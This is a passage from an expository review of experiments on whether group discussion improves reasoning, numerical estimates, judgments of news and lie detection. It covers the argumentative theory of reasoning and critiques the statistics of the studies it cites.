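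They also used a simple model to estimate how far such an argument would spread. Suppose that 10 percent of people find the answer alone. Each of the others hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. If the argument is correct, there is a probability t that the listener accepts it and can explain it in turn. The share of people with a correct argument, p, then settles where

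p = 0.1 + 0.9 × t × p, which gives p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t).

If t is 0.5, about 18 percent of people end up with a correct argument. If each person hears three arguments instead of one, the share rises to about half, because three arguments are more likely to include a correct one. A discussion among several people has the same advantage over a conversation between two people.

### The argumentative theory

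People who accept a poor reason for their own answer can often recognize a better one when somebody else offers it. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), explain this with an evolutionary hypothesis, the argumentative theory of reasoning. By "reasoning" they mean thinking about reasons for a conclusion, which is different from the many inferences that people make without being aware of any reasons. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

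1. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listening cost people too much, they would stop, and communication would break down.
2. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust a speaker and by checking whether a claim fits what they already believe. This protection also leads them to reject some true and useful claims.
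3. A speaker whom others do not trust enough can still convince them by starting from something they already accept, and showing that it would be inconsistent to reject her conclusion.
4. Both sides benefit from such arguments, so reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments and to evaluate them.
5. People who produce arguments want to convince, so they should look for reasons on their own side. People who evaluate arguments want to avoid being misled without missing something true, so they should reject weak reasons and accept strong ones.

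Plenty of evidence shows that people are one-sided when they reason alone. *Natural born arguers*, an article on what the theory means for teaching, describes both myside bias, a tendency to look for reasons that support one's own position, and "laziness," a failure to check whether those reasons are any good. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Someone may say that the ball costs 10 cents because 10 cents and $1 make $1.10. She could find the mistake by checking whether the bat then costs $1 more than the ball, but most people don't. According to the article, paying people for correct answers makes no difference, and educated, open-minded people have a myside bias too.

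Being lazy about one's own reasons makes more sense in conversation than when thinking alone, because a speaker doesn't need to anticipate every objection if her listener will raise the ones that matter.

The claim that people are *more* critical of others' reasons than of their own needs separate evidence. The experiments on the Paul and Linda puzzle show that people can recognize a good argument after accepting a bad one of their own, but not that they would have rejected the bad one if somebody else had offered it. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask people to judge the same reason both as their own and as another person's.

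### Objections to the theory

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people reason rather poorly in experiments and often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. He also accepts that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. But he argues that, if so, people came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions too.

Mercier and Sperber's account allows that solitary reasoning can be useful. They say that reasoning may have several useful effects but is best adapted to argument, just as people use their feet for both running and walking, though the foot's shape suits walking better. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much solitary reasoning achieves, and the poor results on simple puzzles cannot settle that for people who spend months on a problem they know well.

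*Reasoning as a lie detection device*, a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article, objects that the biological function of reasoning cannot be to improve shared knowledge, because natural selection favors more selfish behavior. It argues that people reason with others to advertise their ability to detect lies and errors, and that better shared knowledge is at best a side effect. Mercier and Sperber can reply that their theory does not require generosity either, since speakers gain by persuading and listeners gain by not being misled. The dispute may matter little for filtering arguments, because on both accounts people have a motive to find faults in what others say. They might behave differently if finding a fault brought them no credit.

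In *Why we argue*, Hicks agrees with a co-author that people reason in order to argue, but objects that the theory does not explain what argument is for. Mercier and Sperber answer that arguments make communication more reliable. Hicks finds this too narrow because they do not explain how arguments do this.

The group experiments give the evolutionary claim only limited support, because a person with a general ability to follow logic would also recognize the solution to the Paul and Linda puzzle when she heard it, whatever purpose that ability evolved for. But discussion can filter arguments even if the theory is wrong about evolution, as long as people can find faults in each other's reasons that they miss in their own.

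### How much people expect from discussion

People seem to underestimate how much discussion helps, at least on logic puzzles. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people in six studies to solve the Wason card task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on it. The participants included Americans, Indians, Japanese people, European managers and psychologists of reasoning. Participants in every sample underestimated the benefit of discussion, even after the researchers had explained the correct answer to them and even after solving the problem in groups themselves.

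Mercier and colleagues worry that such low expectations of discussion could keep people from making good use of work teams and deliberative assemblies. But the card task is unusually favorable to discussion, because one person can prove the answer to the others. People who underestimate discussion on that task may judge its value accurately, or even overestimate it, on questions that nobody can settle by proof.

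### The conditions for good discussion

The theory implies that members need to disagree for discussion to help. If everyone favors the same answer, they will all look for reasons to support it and have little motive to criticize those reasons. *Natural born arguers* warns that piling up unexamined reasons can make even a solitary thinker overconfident and more extreme. But disagreement does not seem strictly necessary on a puzzle with a provable answer, since three of the groups in Neuchâtel found the solution although every member had started with the same wrong answer.

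Members also need a shared interest in being right. The theory describes argument as cooperative because people must listen and be ready to change their minds, even though each speaker is trying to win. Nobody in these experiments stood to gain from the wrong answer about Linda. Someone whose job or reputation depended on a conclusion might keep defending it after seeing the flaw, and the experiments cannot show how a group would respond to that.

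Finally, listeners must be free to reply. In Lovrec's experiment, about half of the students read out their arguments and listened to the others' without discussing them, while the rest also discussed each problem. Both groups improved, but the students who discussed the problems did better on two of the four tasks and corrected a larger share of their wrong answers. An argument may not address a listener's particular doubt. In a discussion, someone who still thinks the ball costs 10 cents can say so, and another person can ask her what the bat would cost.

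## How discussion changes numerical estimates

Anyone who has solved the bat-and-ball problem can prove the answer to the rest of the group, but hardly anyone can do that for the number of elevators in the Empire State Building. One member may know something useful, such as the number of floors, but there is no agreed rule for calculating the answer from it, so the others have to decide which guess sounds most plausible.

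Estimates are also a harder test of whether discussion helps, because the average of several guesses at a number is often fairly accurate before anyone speaks. On the Wason card task, the majority answer before discussion is almost always wrong.

### Seeing numbers without hearing reasons

In some experiments people see one another's estimates and nothing else. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people for quantities such as the population of a city. Each person answered five times, and between rounds some of them learned the average answer in their group of 12. Their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the groups' averages did not become more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, making the group a worse guide for an outsider.

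The group gained nothing, although Mercier and Claidière report that the participants' individual answers improved. Individual guesses can improve while their mean stays the same. Suppose that four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high, then see each other's numbers and revise their guesses to 350, 380, 420 and 450. Every guess is now closer to the true height of 324 metres, but the mean is still 400. An outsider who saw only the new guesses would probably conclude, wrongly, that the tower was between 350 and 450 metres high.

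Seeing other people's estimates can sometimes make the average more accurate even without discussion. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralized network, in which everyone saw the answer of one central person, or a control condition. Participants could revise their answers twice but could not talk. The average became more accurate in the decentralized networks. In the centralized ones, it improved only if the central person's guess pulled it toward the truth. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, therefore treats centralization, the concentration of influence in a few people, as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

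The result for decentralized networks needs explaining, because the mean would not change if everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward the average of the others. Suppose three people guess 300, 500 and 800 metres. If each moves halfway toward the average of the other two, their guesses become 475, 525 and 600, and the mean stays at 533. In the experiment, however, people with more accurate guesses changed them less. If the person who guessed 300 moves only a tenth of the way, her new guess is 335 and the mean drops to 487, which is closer to the correct answer of 324. A group can therefore benefit from its better-informed members without hearing their reasons, as long as those members change their guesses less than the others do.

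### Numbers compared with conversation

In a later experiment, reported in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) compared discussion with the exchange of numerical estimates alone. They recruited 4,000 people online and randomly assigned them to groups of 20, each of which worked on one question. A hundred groups discussed their question in a chatroom for three minutes. In the other hundred, members spent the same time looking at each other's answers and revising their own. The average estimate became more accurate in 54 percent of the groups that talked and 45 percent of the groups that saw only numbers, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50 percent.

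The researchers had predicted that discussion would help some groups and harm others. They assumed that the most influential person in a conversation pulls the group's average toward their own guess. If influential people are no more accurate than anyone else, the chance that they pull the average in the right direction equals the share of members whose first guesses lie on the same side of the average as the truth.

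Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower, which is 330 metres high, is 100, 150, 200 and 550 metres high. The mean is 250 metres, and three of the four guesses are below it. If the person who said 200 dominates the conversation, so that her guess counts for 40 percent of the new average and the other three share the rest equally, the average falls to 240. If the person who said 550 dominates equally, it rises to 310. His guess is off by 220 metres, but he is the only one of the four whose influence would move the average closer to the true height.

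The results fitted this account. When most members' first guesses were on the same side of the group's initial average as the true answer, discussion improved the average in 69 percent of groups. When most were on the other side, discussion improved it in only 40 percent. Data from earlier experiments gave similar figures, 66 and 36 percent. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the distribution of first guesses made little difference. Groups were also more likely to improve if the person who sent the most messages had started on the same side of the average as the true answer, although talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

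This counts against the idea that discussion filters arguments. If members had been adopting the better-supported estimates, discussion should have helped most groups even when the majority started on the wrong side. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) draw a similar condition from earlier forecasting research, in which group deliberation improved answers only if the more knowledgeable members were also more confident and contributed more. Still, a chatroom of 20 strangers is a poor place to examine reasons, since each would have only nine seconds if they took turns. The experiment was also too small to show that talking worked better than exchanging numbers in the favorable cases or worse in the unfavorable ones, because chance could explain both differences.

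### One minute of discussion in an auditorium

Small groups talking face to face have done better. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Then they formed groups of five, with a sixth person who only recorded answers, and had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

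The researchers had complete data for 280 groups of five, or 1,400 people. Each group talked for a minute before giving its answer. The average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49.2 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 estimates made before discussion.

This is possible because averaging more people's guesses does not remove a shared tendency to guess too low or too high. The groups' joint answers showed less of this bias than the average of their members' first guesses. Discussion also made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, and averaging across groups cancels out the differences between them.

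The same reasoning explains why one group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five silent guesses, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion gave an advantage only with three or more groups. Based on this experiment, a single committee has little reason to expect that its answer after a minute's discussion will be more accurate than the average of its members' written guesses. Discussion is more useful to someone who can consult several committees that have not spoken to each other.

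Individual members' error fell by 31 percent on average between their first and last private answers. Answering a second time does not seem to explain this improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3 percent between the first and second attempts. The comparison is imperfect because every group discussed the same four questions. Those questions may have been easier to improve on, and groups spent an extra minute on each.

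Navajas and colleagues also looked for signs that the groups had exchanged reasons. They calculated what each group would have answered under seven simple rules, such as taking the median guess, following the most confident member or weighting guesses by confidence. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. In a second experiment, 100 students rated how much various procedures had contributed to their group's answers. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7 out of 10, while following whoever had sounded more confident received between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question. Such ratings are weak evidence, because people don't always know why they changed their minds and may favor the most flattering explanation, which here was reasoning together.

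### Splitting a problem into parts

Some of the same researchers moved the experiment to chatrooms and kept the transcripts to see how groups reach their estimates. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) distinguish two methods. A group can share its members' guesses and combine them, or it can split the quantity into parts, estimate each part roughly and calculate a new answer. They call the second method collective Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to ask his students how many piano tuners there were in Chicago.

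Their example is the four people who guessed 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres for the Eiffel Tower. If they combine their guesses by dropping the highest and the lowest and averaging the other two, they get 350 metres. If they set their guesses aside, they might reason that the tower is about as tall as a building with 100 floors, and that a floor is about 3.5 metres high:

100 floors × 3.5 metres per floor = 350 metres.

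Both methods miss by 26 metres, but the second gives the members something to argue about. Someone who thinks floors are usually 3 metres high can say so, and the estimate becomes 300 metres. Nobody can correct a guess of 500 metres this way if it came without a reason.

Splitting a problem into parts doesn't guarantee a good answer, because errors in the parts multiply. If a group estimating a building's height overestimates both the number of floors and the height of each floor by 20 percent, its answer is 44 percent too high. If it overestimates the number of floors by 20 percent but underestimates the height of each by 20 percent, the errors nearly cancel and its answer is only 4 percent too low. Splitting helps most when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, or when different members know about different parts.

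**Study 1** tested what groups do without instructions. In 125 groups of four, members answered eight questions alone, discussed four of them, chosen at random, for up to five minutes each, and then answered all eight again alone. To compare errors across questions, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured error in units of the typical distance between people's answers and the median answer. The average of a group's first guesses had an error of 1.18, and the group's agreed answer had an error of 0.72, 39 percent less. Here even a single group was typically more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses, perhaps because it had five minutes instead of one.

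Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored how much each group had combined guesses and how much it had split the problem into parts. Groups that did more splitting had smaller errors. These groups had not started with better guesses. They talked for longer, but the length of a conversation did not predict its accuracy. The correlation between splitting and error was only −0.20, so differences in method accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in error. Other raters scored how much the groups had exchanged reasons of any kind, and their scores closely matched the scores for splitting. Study 1 therefore does not show whether splitting has an advantage over other kinds of reasoning.

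Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that members with more accurate or more confident first guesses did not send more messages than the others. They concluded that a few dominant individuals did not cause the improvement. This doesn't quite follow, because one person may have dominated each conversation without being more accurate or more confident than the rest, much as the most talkative members did in the chatrooms that Becker and colleagues studied.

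Study 2 was a randomized test with 60 groups of four. Half the groups watched a short video with instructions to split the problem into parts, and the other half watched one with instructions to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. Because all the groups could talk freely, this design comes closer than the chatroom experiment with groups of 20 to isolating what sharing reasons adds to sharing numbers.

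Groups told to split the problem made slightly smaller errors. The standardized difference (the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the errors) was 0.26. If the errors followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen group from the splitting condition would make a smaller error than one from the other condition about 57 percent of the time. A rank-based test narrowly reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.039), but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, praises the research but notes that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered test. The test also treated each conversation as independent, although groups contributed at least two each on average, which probably overstates the certainty of the result.

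It is also unclear which instruction made the difference, because every group in Study 2 received instructions. In Study 1, raters judged that about two thirds of the conversations relied more on splitting than on combining guesses, without the groups being told to do so. Telling people to combine their numbers may therefore have made some groups do worse by discouraging them from splitting, as they otherwise would have.

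People can also split a problem into parts on their own. Salikutluk and Jäkel gave ten students 30 seconds for a gut answer to each question, such as how many smartphone users there are in Dhaka, then up to eight minutes to work out a better one using the internet. One approach was to look up the city's population and guess what share of people had a smartphone. The students' second answers were significantly more accurate, even though some were pure guesses. So groups that split a problem may do well simply because splitting it helps.

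Study 3 tested whether discussion improves estimates more than working alone. All 160 participants were told to split the problem, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing their calculations into an empty chatroom. Both conditions improved on the questions they had worked through, but the groups improved more, with a standardized difference of 0.58. The conditions did not detectably differ on the other questions. A simple comparison of all final private answers also favored the groups, but by a smaller difference of 0.26 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.44).

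The transcripts suggest one reason for the advantage. People in groups more often wrote that a quantity was "too much" or "too little," and conversations with more of this language led to more accurate private answers afterward. This fits the idea of discussion as a filter, in which one person proposes that a floor is five metres high and another objects. But the analysis was exploratory, and the main tests compared individuals with individuals. A group member can benefit from three other people's guesses at each part, and some of the errors in those guesses will cancel out. To show that criticism adds more than this, researchers would have to compare each group with the average of four people who had each broken the problem into parts on their own.

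### Logical, factual and ethical problems in larger crowds

Mercier and Claidière compared estimates with other kinds of question in a single experiment. At a science festival in 11 French towns, 1,958 visitors took part in 33 groups of about 20 to more than 200 people. Each group received one problem. People thought about it in silence for five minutes, then discussed it with up to eight immediate neighbors for another ten. They wrote down their current answer every minute.

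Two of the problems were logical, the Paul and Linda puzzle and a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a candy. Two were factual, and two were ethical. The results for the problems with a correct answer were as follows:

| Problem | Individual answers before and after discussion | The group's majority or average |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 12% correct, then 84% | Wrong in every group before, right in every group after |
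| Baguette and candy | 41% correct, then 91% | Right in two groups before, right in every group after |
| Elevators in the Empire State Building (73) | Average error of 55, then 48 | More accurate in all six groups |
| Goals in the 2010 World Cup (145) | Average error of 96, then 52 | More accurate in two groups, less accurate in two |

On the logical problems, discussion turned a minority view into a near consensus even in crowds of this size. Answers to the two factual problems improved in different ways. Most people had guessed too few elevators, and their guesses shifted upward as a whole during the discussion, an improvement that averaging cannot provide. Guesses about the World Cup were scattered on both sides of the correct number, and discussion mainly moved the extreme ones closer to the rest. Individual errors nearly halved, but the average guess was no closer to the correct number.

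Mercier and Claidière argue that people were following arguments and not merely conforming. In nine of the ten groups with a factual problem, people on average moved more toward the correct answer than toward the group's initial average. Someone who knew that the tournament had 64 matches, for instance, might have argued for 160 goals by assuming two and a half per match. But the researchers recorded answers, not conversations, and people could have produced the same shift by simply copying a few well-informed neighbors.

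Unlike Claidière and colleagues' earlier experiment, this one had no groups that stayed silent throughout. Errors on the factual problems fell only once people began to talk, so extra thinking time is an unlikely explanation. Merely hearing the neighbors' numbers could still explain the improvement.

The ethical problems asked how much money someone should receive for losing a little finger in a work accident, or for finding earthworms in a restaurant meal. These questions have no correct answer, and Mercier and Claidière included them as a control. They expected discussion to change people's answers no more than solitary thinking did, and they report that the results matched this prediction. However, they excluded about a quarter of the responses because these did not fit their categories, and they published the detailed results only in a supplement. They warn against drawing strong conclusions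 from these results. If the finding is right, it suggests that discussion does not push opinions in a consistent direction when a question has no correct answer.

### A joint answer that members did not keep

In all of these experiments that measured private answers after discussion, people's errors fell on average, but the average can fall even when few people improve. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence* (Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues, 2018), adolescents as young as 11 guessed the number of sweets in a jar, first alone, then by agreeing on an answer in groups of three, and then alone again.

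For 96 of the 147 participants, the group's answer was closer to the truth than their own first guess. When all 147 answered alone again, only 76 improved on their first guess. So at least 20 people who had agreed to a better answer in the group then privately gave one that was no better than their first guess. The average private error still fell, because a minority whose first guesses had been very far off corrected them by a large amount. The participants' ages made no detectable difference.

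The groups may have reached their joint answers without reasoning about the jar. Their answers were close to the geometric mean of the three first guesses, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. For guesses of 50, 100 and 400 sweets, the ordinary mean is 183 and the geometric mean is 126, because the geometric mean gives less weight to one very high guess. The groups were no more accurate than this formula. The teenagers seem to have given extreme guesses less weight without ignoring them. Ioannou and colleagues suggest that people do this intuitively because they tend to think of numbers in terms of ratios.

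## Whether groups judge factual claims, news and lies better

A group judging a news story has more to discuss than teenagers guessing how many sweets are in a jar, but its members can rarely prove the answer to one another. If the claim is that Rome hosted the first modern Olympics in 1896, someone may remember that it was Athens, but the others must decide whether to trust her memory. With other claims, they can at least discuss whether a figure is plausible or whether the source has a reason to lie.

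If discussion only makes people more suspicious, they will reject more true claims as well as more false ones. Discernment, the ability to rate true claims as more credible than false ones, is therefore a better measure of success than the share of false claims people reject. Suppose people believe 60 percent of true stories and 40 percent of false ones before a discussion. If those figures fall to 50 and 30 percent afterward, people have become more doubtful but no more discerning, because the gap is still 20 points. If they instead still believe 60 percent of true stories but only 30 percent of false ones, the gap has grown to 30 points and their discernment has improved.

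### Voting on political facts with and without a chat

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge political and general statements, half of them true. Of the 32 statements in the full set, 16 concerned facts, mostly about policy, such as whether unemployment had fallen since 2017. The other 16 were claims by politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false.

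Each student first rated how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then voted "true" or "false" in groups of five, and each member could earn a dollar if the majority was right. In some sessions they voted without contact, and in others they could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes. Afterward everyone saw how their group had voted and rated the statement again.

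Majorities were right 53 percent of the time without a chat and 60 percent with one. Burdea and Woon then sorted the statements by how many students had leaned the right way in their first ratings. They called a statement easy if more than 60 percent had done so and hard if fewer than 40 percent had. The effect of the chat depended heavily on difficulty:

| Share of correct answers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
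|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes without a chat | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| Individual votes after a chat | 81% | 57% | 44% |
| Majority decisions without a chat | 92% | 52% | 22% |
| Majority decisions after a chat | 83% | 56% | 44% |

On easy statements, the chat seems to have made individual votes better and majority decisions worse. Suppose, as an example of how both can happen, that there are five groups of five people. Without discussion, four members vote correctly in each of four groups, and three do in the fifth, so 19 of the 25 votes (76 percent) and all five majorities are right. Now suppose that the groups talk and everyone in each group comes to agree, with four groups choosing the right answer and one the wrong answer. Then 20 votes (80 percent) are right, but only four majorities are.

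The students' votes changed in much the same way. Without a chat, 15 to 20 percent of votes were unanimous, and after one, 65 to 70 percent were. Condorcet's formula predicts that five independent voters who are each right 77 percent of the time will produce a correct majority 92 percent of the time, which is what the silent groups achieved. Independent voters who are each right 81 percent of the time would reach 95 percent. But members who mostly vote alike lose most of the advantage of majority voting, and the groups that chatted reached 83 percent.

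Agreement also accounts for part of the improvement on hard statements. If each silent group had followed one randomly chosen member, its decision would have been right 33 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. So about half of the rise from 22 to 44 percent could have come from members agreeing with each other, whether or not they had reasoned well. The other half requires better individual votes. The share of individual votes that were correct rose from 33 to 44 percent, which is the clearer sign that talking helped.

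The groups also didn't just adopt what most members already thought. If they had, their decisions would have been about as accurate as those of the silent majorities at every level of difficulty.

Burdea and Woon suggest that reasoning together may have created doubt and confusion about easy statements. Their evidence is that groups did worse on these statements when more of their messages were replies to earlier ones. Confusion may have misled some groups, but the loss of independence alone can explain the drop, and individual votes on easy statements did not get worse on average.

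The split by difficulty was exploratory. The researchers expected difficulty to matter, but they could not know beforehand which statements would be easy, and they had not predicted that discussion would make some judgments worse. The pattern remained when they left out the easiest and hardest statements. When they analyzed politicians' claims and facts separately, the gain on hard statements was significant only for politicians' claims, and the loss on easy statements was significant only for facts. Another experiment would have to repeat the result before anyone could rely on it.

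### What the students wrote to each other

The second round of ratings helps to separate the effect of talking from the effect of seeing votes. On hard statements, the average probability that students gave to the correct answer fell from 39 to 36 percent among those who had only seen votes, but rose from 39 to 43 percent among those who had also chatted. On easy statements, both sets of students ended at 73 percent. The messages therefore seem to have improved accuracy in a way that votes alone did not, but only where most people had started out wrong.

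It is less clear that arguments were what they added. One group discussed the false statement that the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States had increased since 2007. Four members wrote that they had said "true" or thought the answer was true, and that was the whole conversation. Other groups exchanged facts and objections. Two raters classified about 20 percent of the messages about easy statements as facts or arguments, compared with 29 percent for medium statements and 26 percent for hard ones. But groups with a larger share of these messages were not more accurate.

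The views of a few members predicted accuracy better. A group was about 28 percentage points more likely to be right if its most talkative member had leaned the right way beforehand, and about 27 points more likely if its most confident member had. Each additional member who had leaned the right way added less than five points. This resembles the influence of talkative members on numerical estimates in large chatrooms. These results don't rule out filtering, because people who know something about a topic may talk more and feel surer.

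The results varied widely between statements. After chatting, every group correctly rejected the claim about the Olympics in Rome. But every group that chatted also rejected a senator's claim that 90 percent of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales, which PolitiFact had rated true. This may be because a member who remembers that the Games were in Athens can settle the first question, while a figure of 90 percent sounds exaggerated and is easy to argue against.

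### Recognizing false news or doubting all news

If groups find it easier to argue against a claim than for it, discussion should help more with false news than with true news. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, found this pattern among 111 college students who met on video calls in groups of three. The students rated four news stories alone, from 1 ("most likely false") to 6 ("most likely true"). They then discussed two with their group for up to six minutes each, wrote down their own arguments about the other two, and rated all four again.

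The researchers reversed the ratings of false stories, so that a higher score always meant greater accuracy. Scores for the false stories that groups discussed rose from 3.84 to 4.35. Scores for the false stories that students wrote about alone rose from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be due to chance. Discussion therefore improved scores more than writing alone did, though the difference between the two gains only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). For true stories, the average score across both conditions fell from 3.30 to 3.15, which was not significant.

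The results look less impressive as a test of discernment. With the false stories back on the original scale, the students' belief in each kind of story, averaged over discussion and writing, changed as follows:

| Average belief, from 1 to 6 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| False stories | 3.14 | 2.78 |
| Gap between them | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The gap widened by 0.21 points, but the change was not significant (p = 0.102). The fall in belief across all the stories was highly significant (p < 0.001). So the experiment gives strong evidence that the students became more doubtful and only weak evidence that they became more discerning. Carbone and colleagues did not expect true stories to benefit in the same way. They point out that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while only factual evidence can convincingly show that it is true.

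The choice of stories makes the question harder to settle. One false story claimed that Covid vaccines contain formaldehyde, which it linked to tumors, and the other that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. One "real" story was about a Canadian company that makes a version of Nutella containing marijuana. The other, published in an Italian newspaper, claimed that repeated use of surgical masks does more harm than wearing no mask. That claim is open to dispute, and a student who had good reasons to doubt it would have lost points for accuracy.

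The mask story also claims, like the two false ones, that a common health measure does harm. A group that became more skeptical of such claims would have improved on the false stories and done worse on the mask story. With only two true stories, one of them disputable, the experiment cannot show whether discussion makes people better at recognizing true news.

Carbone and colleagues also report signs of a lasting benefit. Students who discussed stories first did better on the false story they later considered alone, and their scores rose from 3.72 to 4.17. Those who began with the solitary task went from 4.04 to 4.00. The researchers argue that the students learned something from the discussion and had not merely become more inclined to answer "false." The lack of a similar order effect on true stories supports this argument, but the problems with those stories make the evidence weaker. The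 students who improved also started lower, so part of their gain may have been regression to the mean.

Students were more likely to follow partners who were more accurate than they were. Of the 45 students whose partners had given better ratings on average, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners had given worse ratings, only 16 got worse. Carbone and colleagues take this as evidence against simple conformity. But a general increase in doubt would produce the same imbalance, because any move toward doubt about a false story counts as an improvement.

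In four groups, all three members had believed the false story before discussing it. After the discussion, five of these 12 students judged it false. Group polarization, the shift of a like-minded group to a more extreme version of its initial view, would instead have made them more convinced. The result is encouraging, but 12 students are too few to establish much.

### Groups against a silent majority

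An experiment at Stanford University gives better evidence of discernment. Researchers chose 40 social media posts about health, civics and science, half of them true. Students judged ten posts each, either alone (124 students) or in a group of three that had to agree on an answer (40 groups).

The groups correctly identified 89.5 percent of the false posts, compared with 82.1 percent for individuals. They did no worse on true posts, correctly identifying 71.0 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for individuals. If the groups had just been more suspicious of every post, they would have identified fewer of the true ones, so they seem to have distinguished true posts from false ones better than individuals did.

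Then the researchers simulated majority votes in nominal groups of three. These groups were right about 84 percent of the posts overall, compared with 80 percent for the real groups. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that discussion worked better than a silent vote.

The researchers also compared the real groups with simulated groups that counted as correct only if all three individuals were right. The simulated groups scored 46 percent, and the researchers took the real groups' higher score as a sign that discussion has some promise. But this standard is too low. Individuals were right about 76 percent of the time, so all three would be right only about 44 percent of the time by chance. The simulation counts every disagreement as a failure, whereas a real group whose members disagree at first can still settle on the right answer.

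### Detecting lies

People are much worse at detecting lies than these students were at spotting false posts. *Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) reports that accuracy in experiments is only slightly above chance, even among trained professionals. Klein and Epley ran four experiments comparing individuals with groups of three. According to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, participants in the first two experiments watched ten videos of people making statements. In the third, they watched *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which contestants try to judge when the others are lying, sometimes with as much as £100,000 at stake.

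Groups detected both white lies and high-stakes lies better than individuals did. *lie detection is a team sport*, a reposted Scientific American report, says that groups detected lies up to 62 percent of the time, while individuals averaged no more than 54 percent in any experiment. A majority of three independent people who are each right 54 percent of the time would be right only 56 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may come from different experiments, but it shows that a vote adds little when everyone is close to guessing. Bownds (2015), in *Groups are better lie detectors than individuals*, quotes Klein and Epley's conclusion that the advantage came from discussion and not from combining individual opinions.

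In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues summarize the research and report that Klein and Epley's groups were better than individuals at detecting lies and no different at recognizing truths. A study by Frank and colleagues found the same. The groups therefore do not appear to have succeeded by assuming that everyone was lying. But Culhane and colleagues found that pairs did no better than individuals, and Park and colleagues found the same for groups of three to six people, although their experiment used only two speakers.

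The timing of the discussion also seems to matter. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that groups did better only if their members talked before reaching a conclusion. Carbone and colleagues likewise note that in Klein and Epley's study, the opinions people had already formed alone limited the benefit of discussion. They suggest that people find it easier to move along a six-point scale, as their own students did, than to take back a definite verdict that someone is lying. People also tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies, which may make them less willing to reconsider.

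### Reading other people's reasons

Hamlin and colleagues tested whether people detect lies better after reading, but not discussing, other people's reasons. They collected written accounts of real and invented holidays and chose 16 that people had judged correctly about 60 percent of the time. Two hundred participants judged each account, read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 other people, and then judged it again. Another 50 people read a short summary of the account instead.

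Overall, the people who read others' reasons became more accurate. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 67.9 percent among those who read 13 sets of reasons and from 65.3 to 66.3 percent among those who read only one other person's, but fell from 61.1 to 58.4 percent among those who read a summary. The difference between the last two changes was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). People who made a second attempt without any advice became less accurate, which gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt.

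The readers made surprisingly little use of the advice. About 70 percent of the verdicts they saw were correct. If that had been true of every account, a reader who adopted the majority view of 13 people would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Most readers evidently didn't do this, and the share of verdicts that contradicted their own did not predict whether they changed their minds. Although they weren't conforming, they also gained little from other people's reasons.

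### When the liar belongs to the group

In all these experiments, the liar was outside the group. Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues (2023) put two liars in each group in *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*. Twenty-two groups, nearly all with five members, met by video to choose one of five job candidates. Everyone saw the résumés, but each member also received notes from a different candidate's interview, which no one else saw. Two members were "spies" who could earn five dollars by getting a weak candidate hired, and they were free to misreport their notes. The others did not know that anyone might be lying.

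Half of the groups hired a weak candidate after a five-minute discussion. The spies had two of the five votes and needed only one more for a majority, but the honest members' private opinions changed too. On average, they ranked one of the weak candidates 3.48 out of five (1 being the best) based on the résumés alone, and 2.69 after the discussion.

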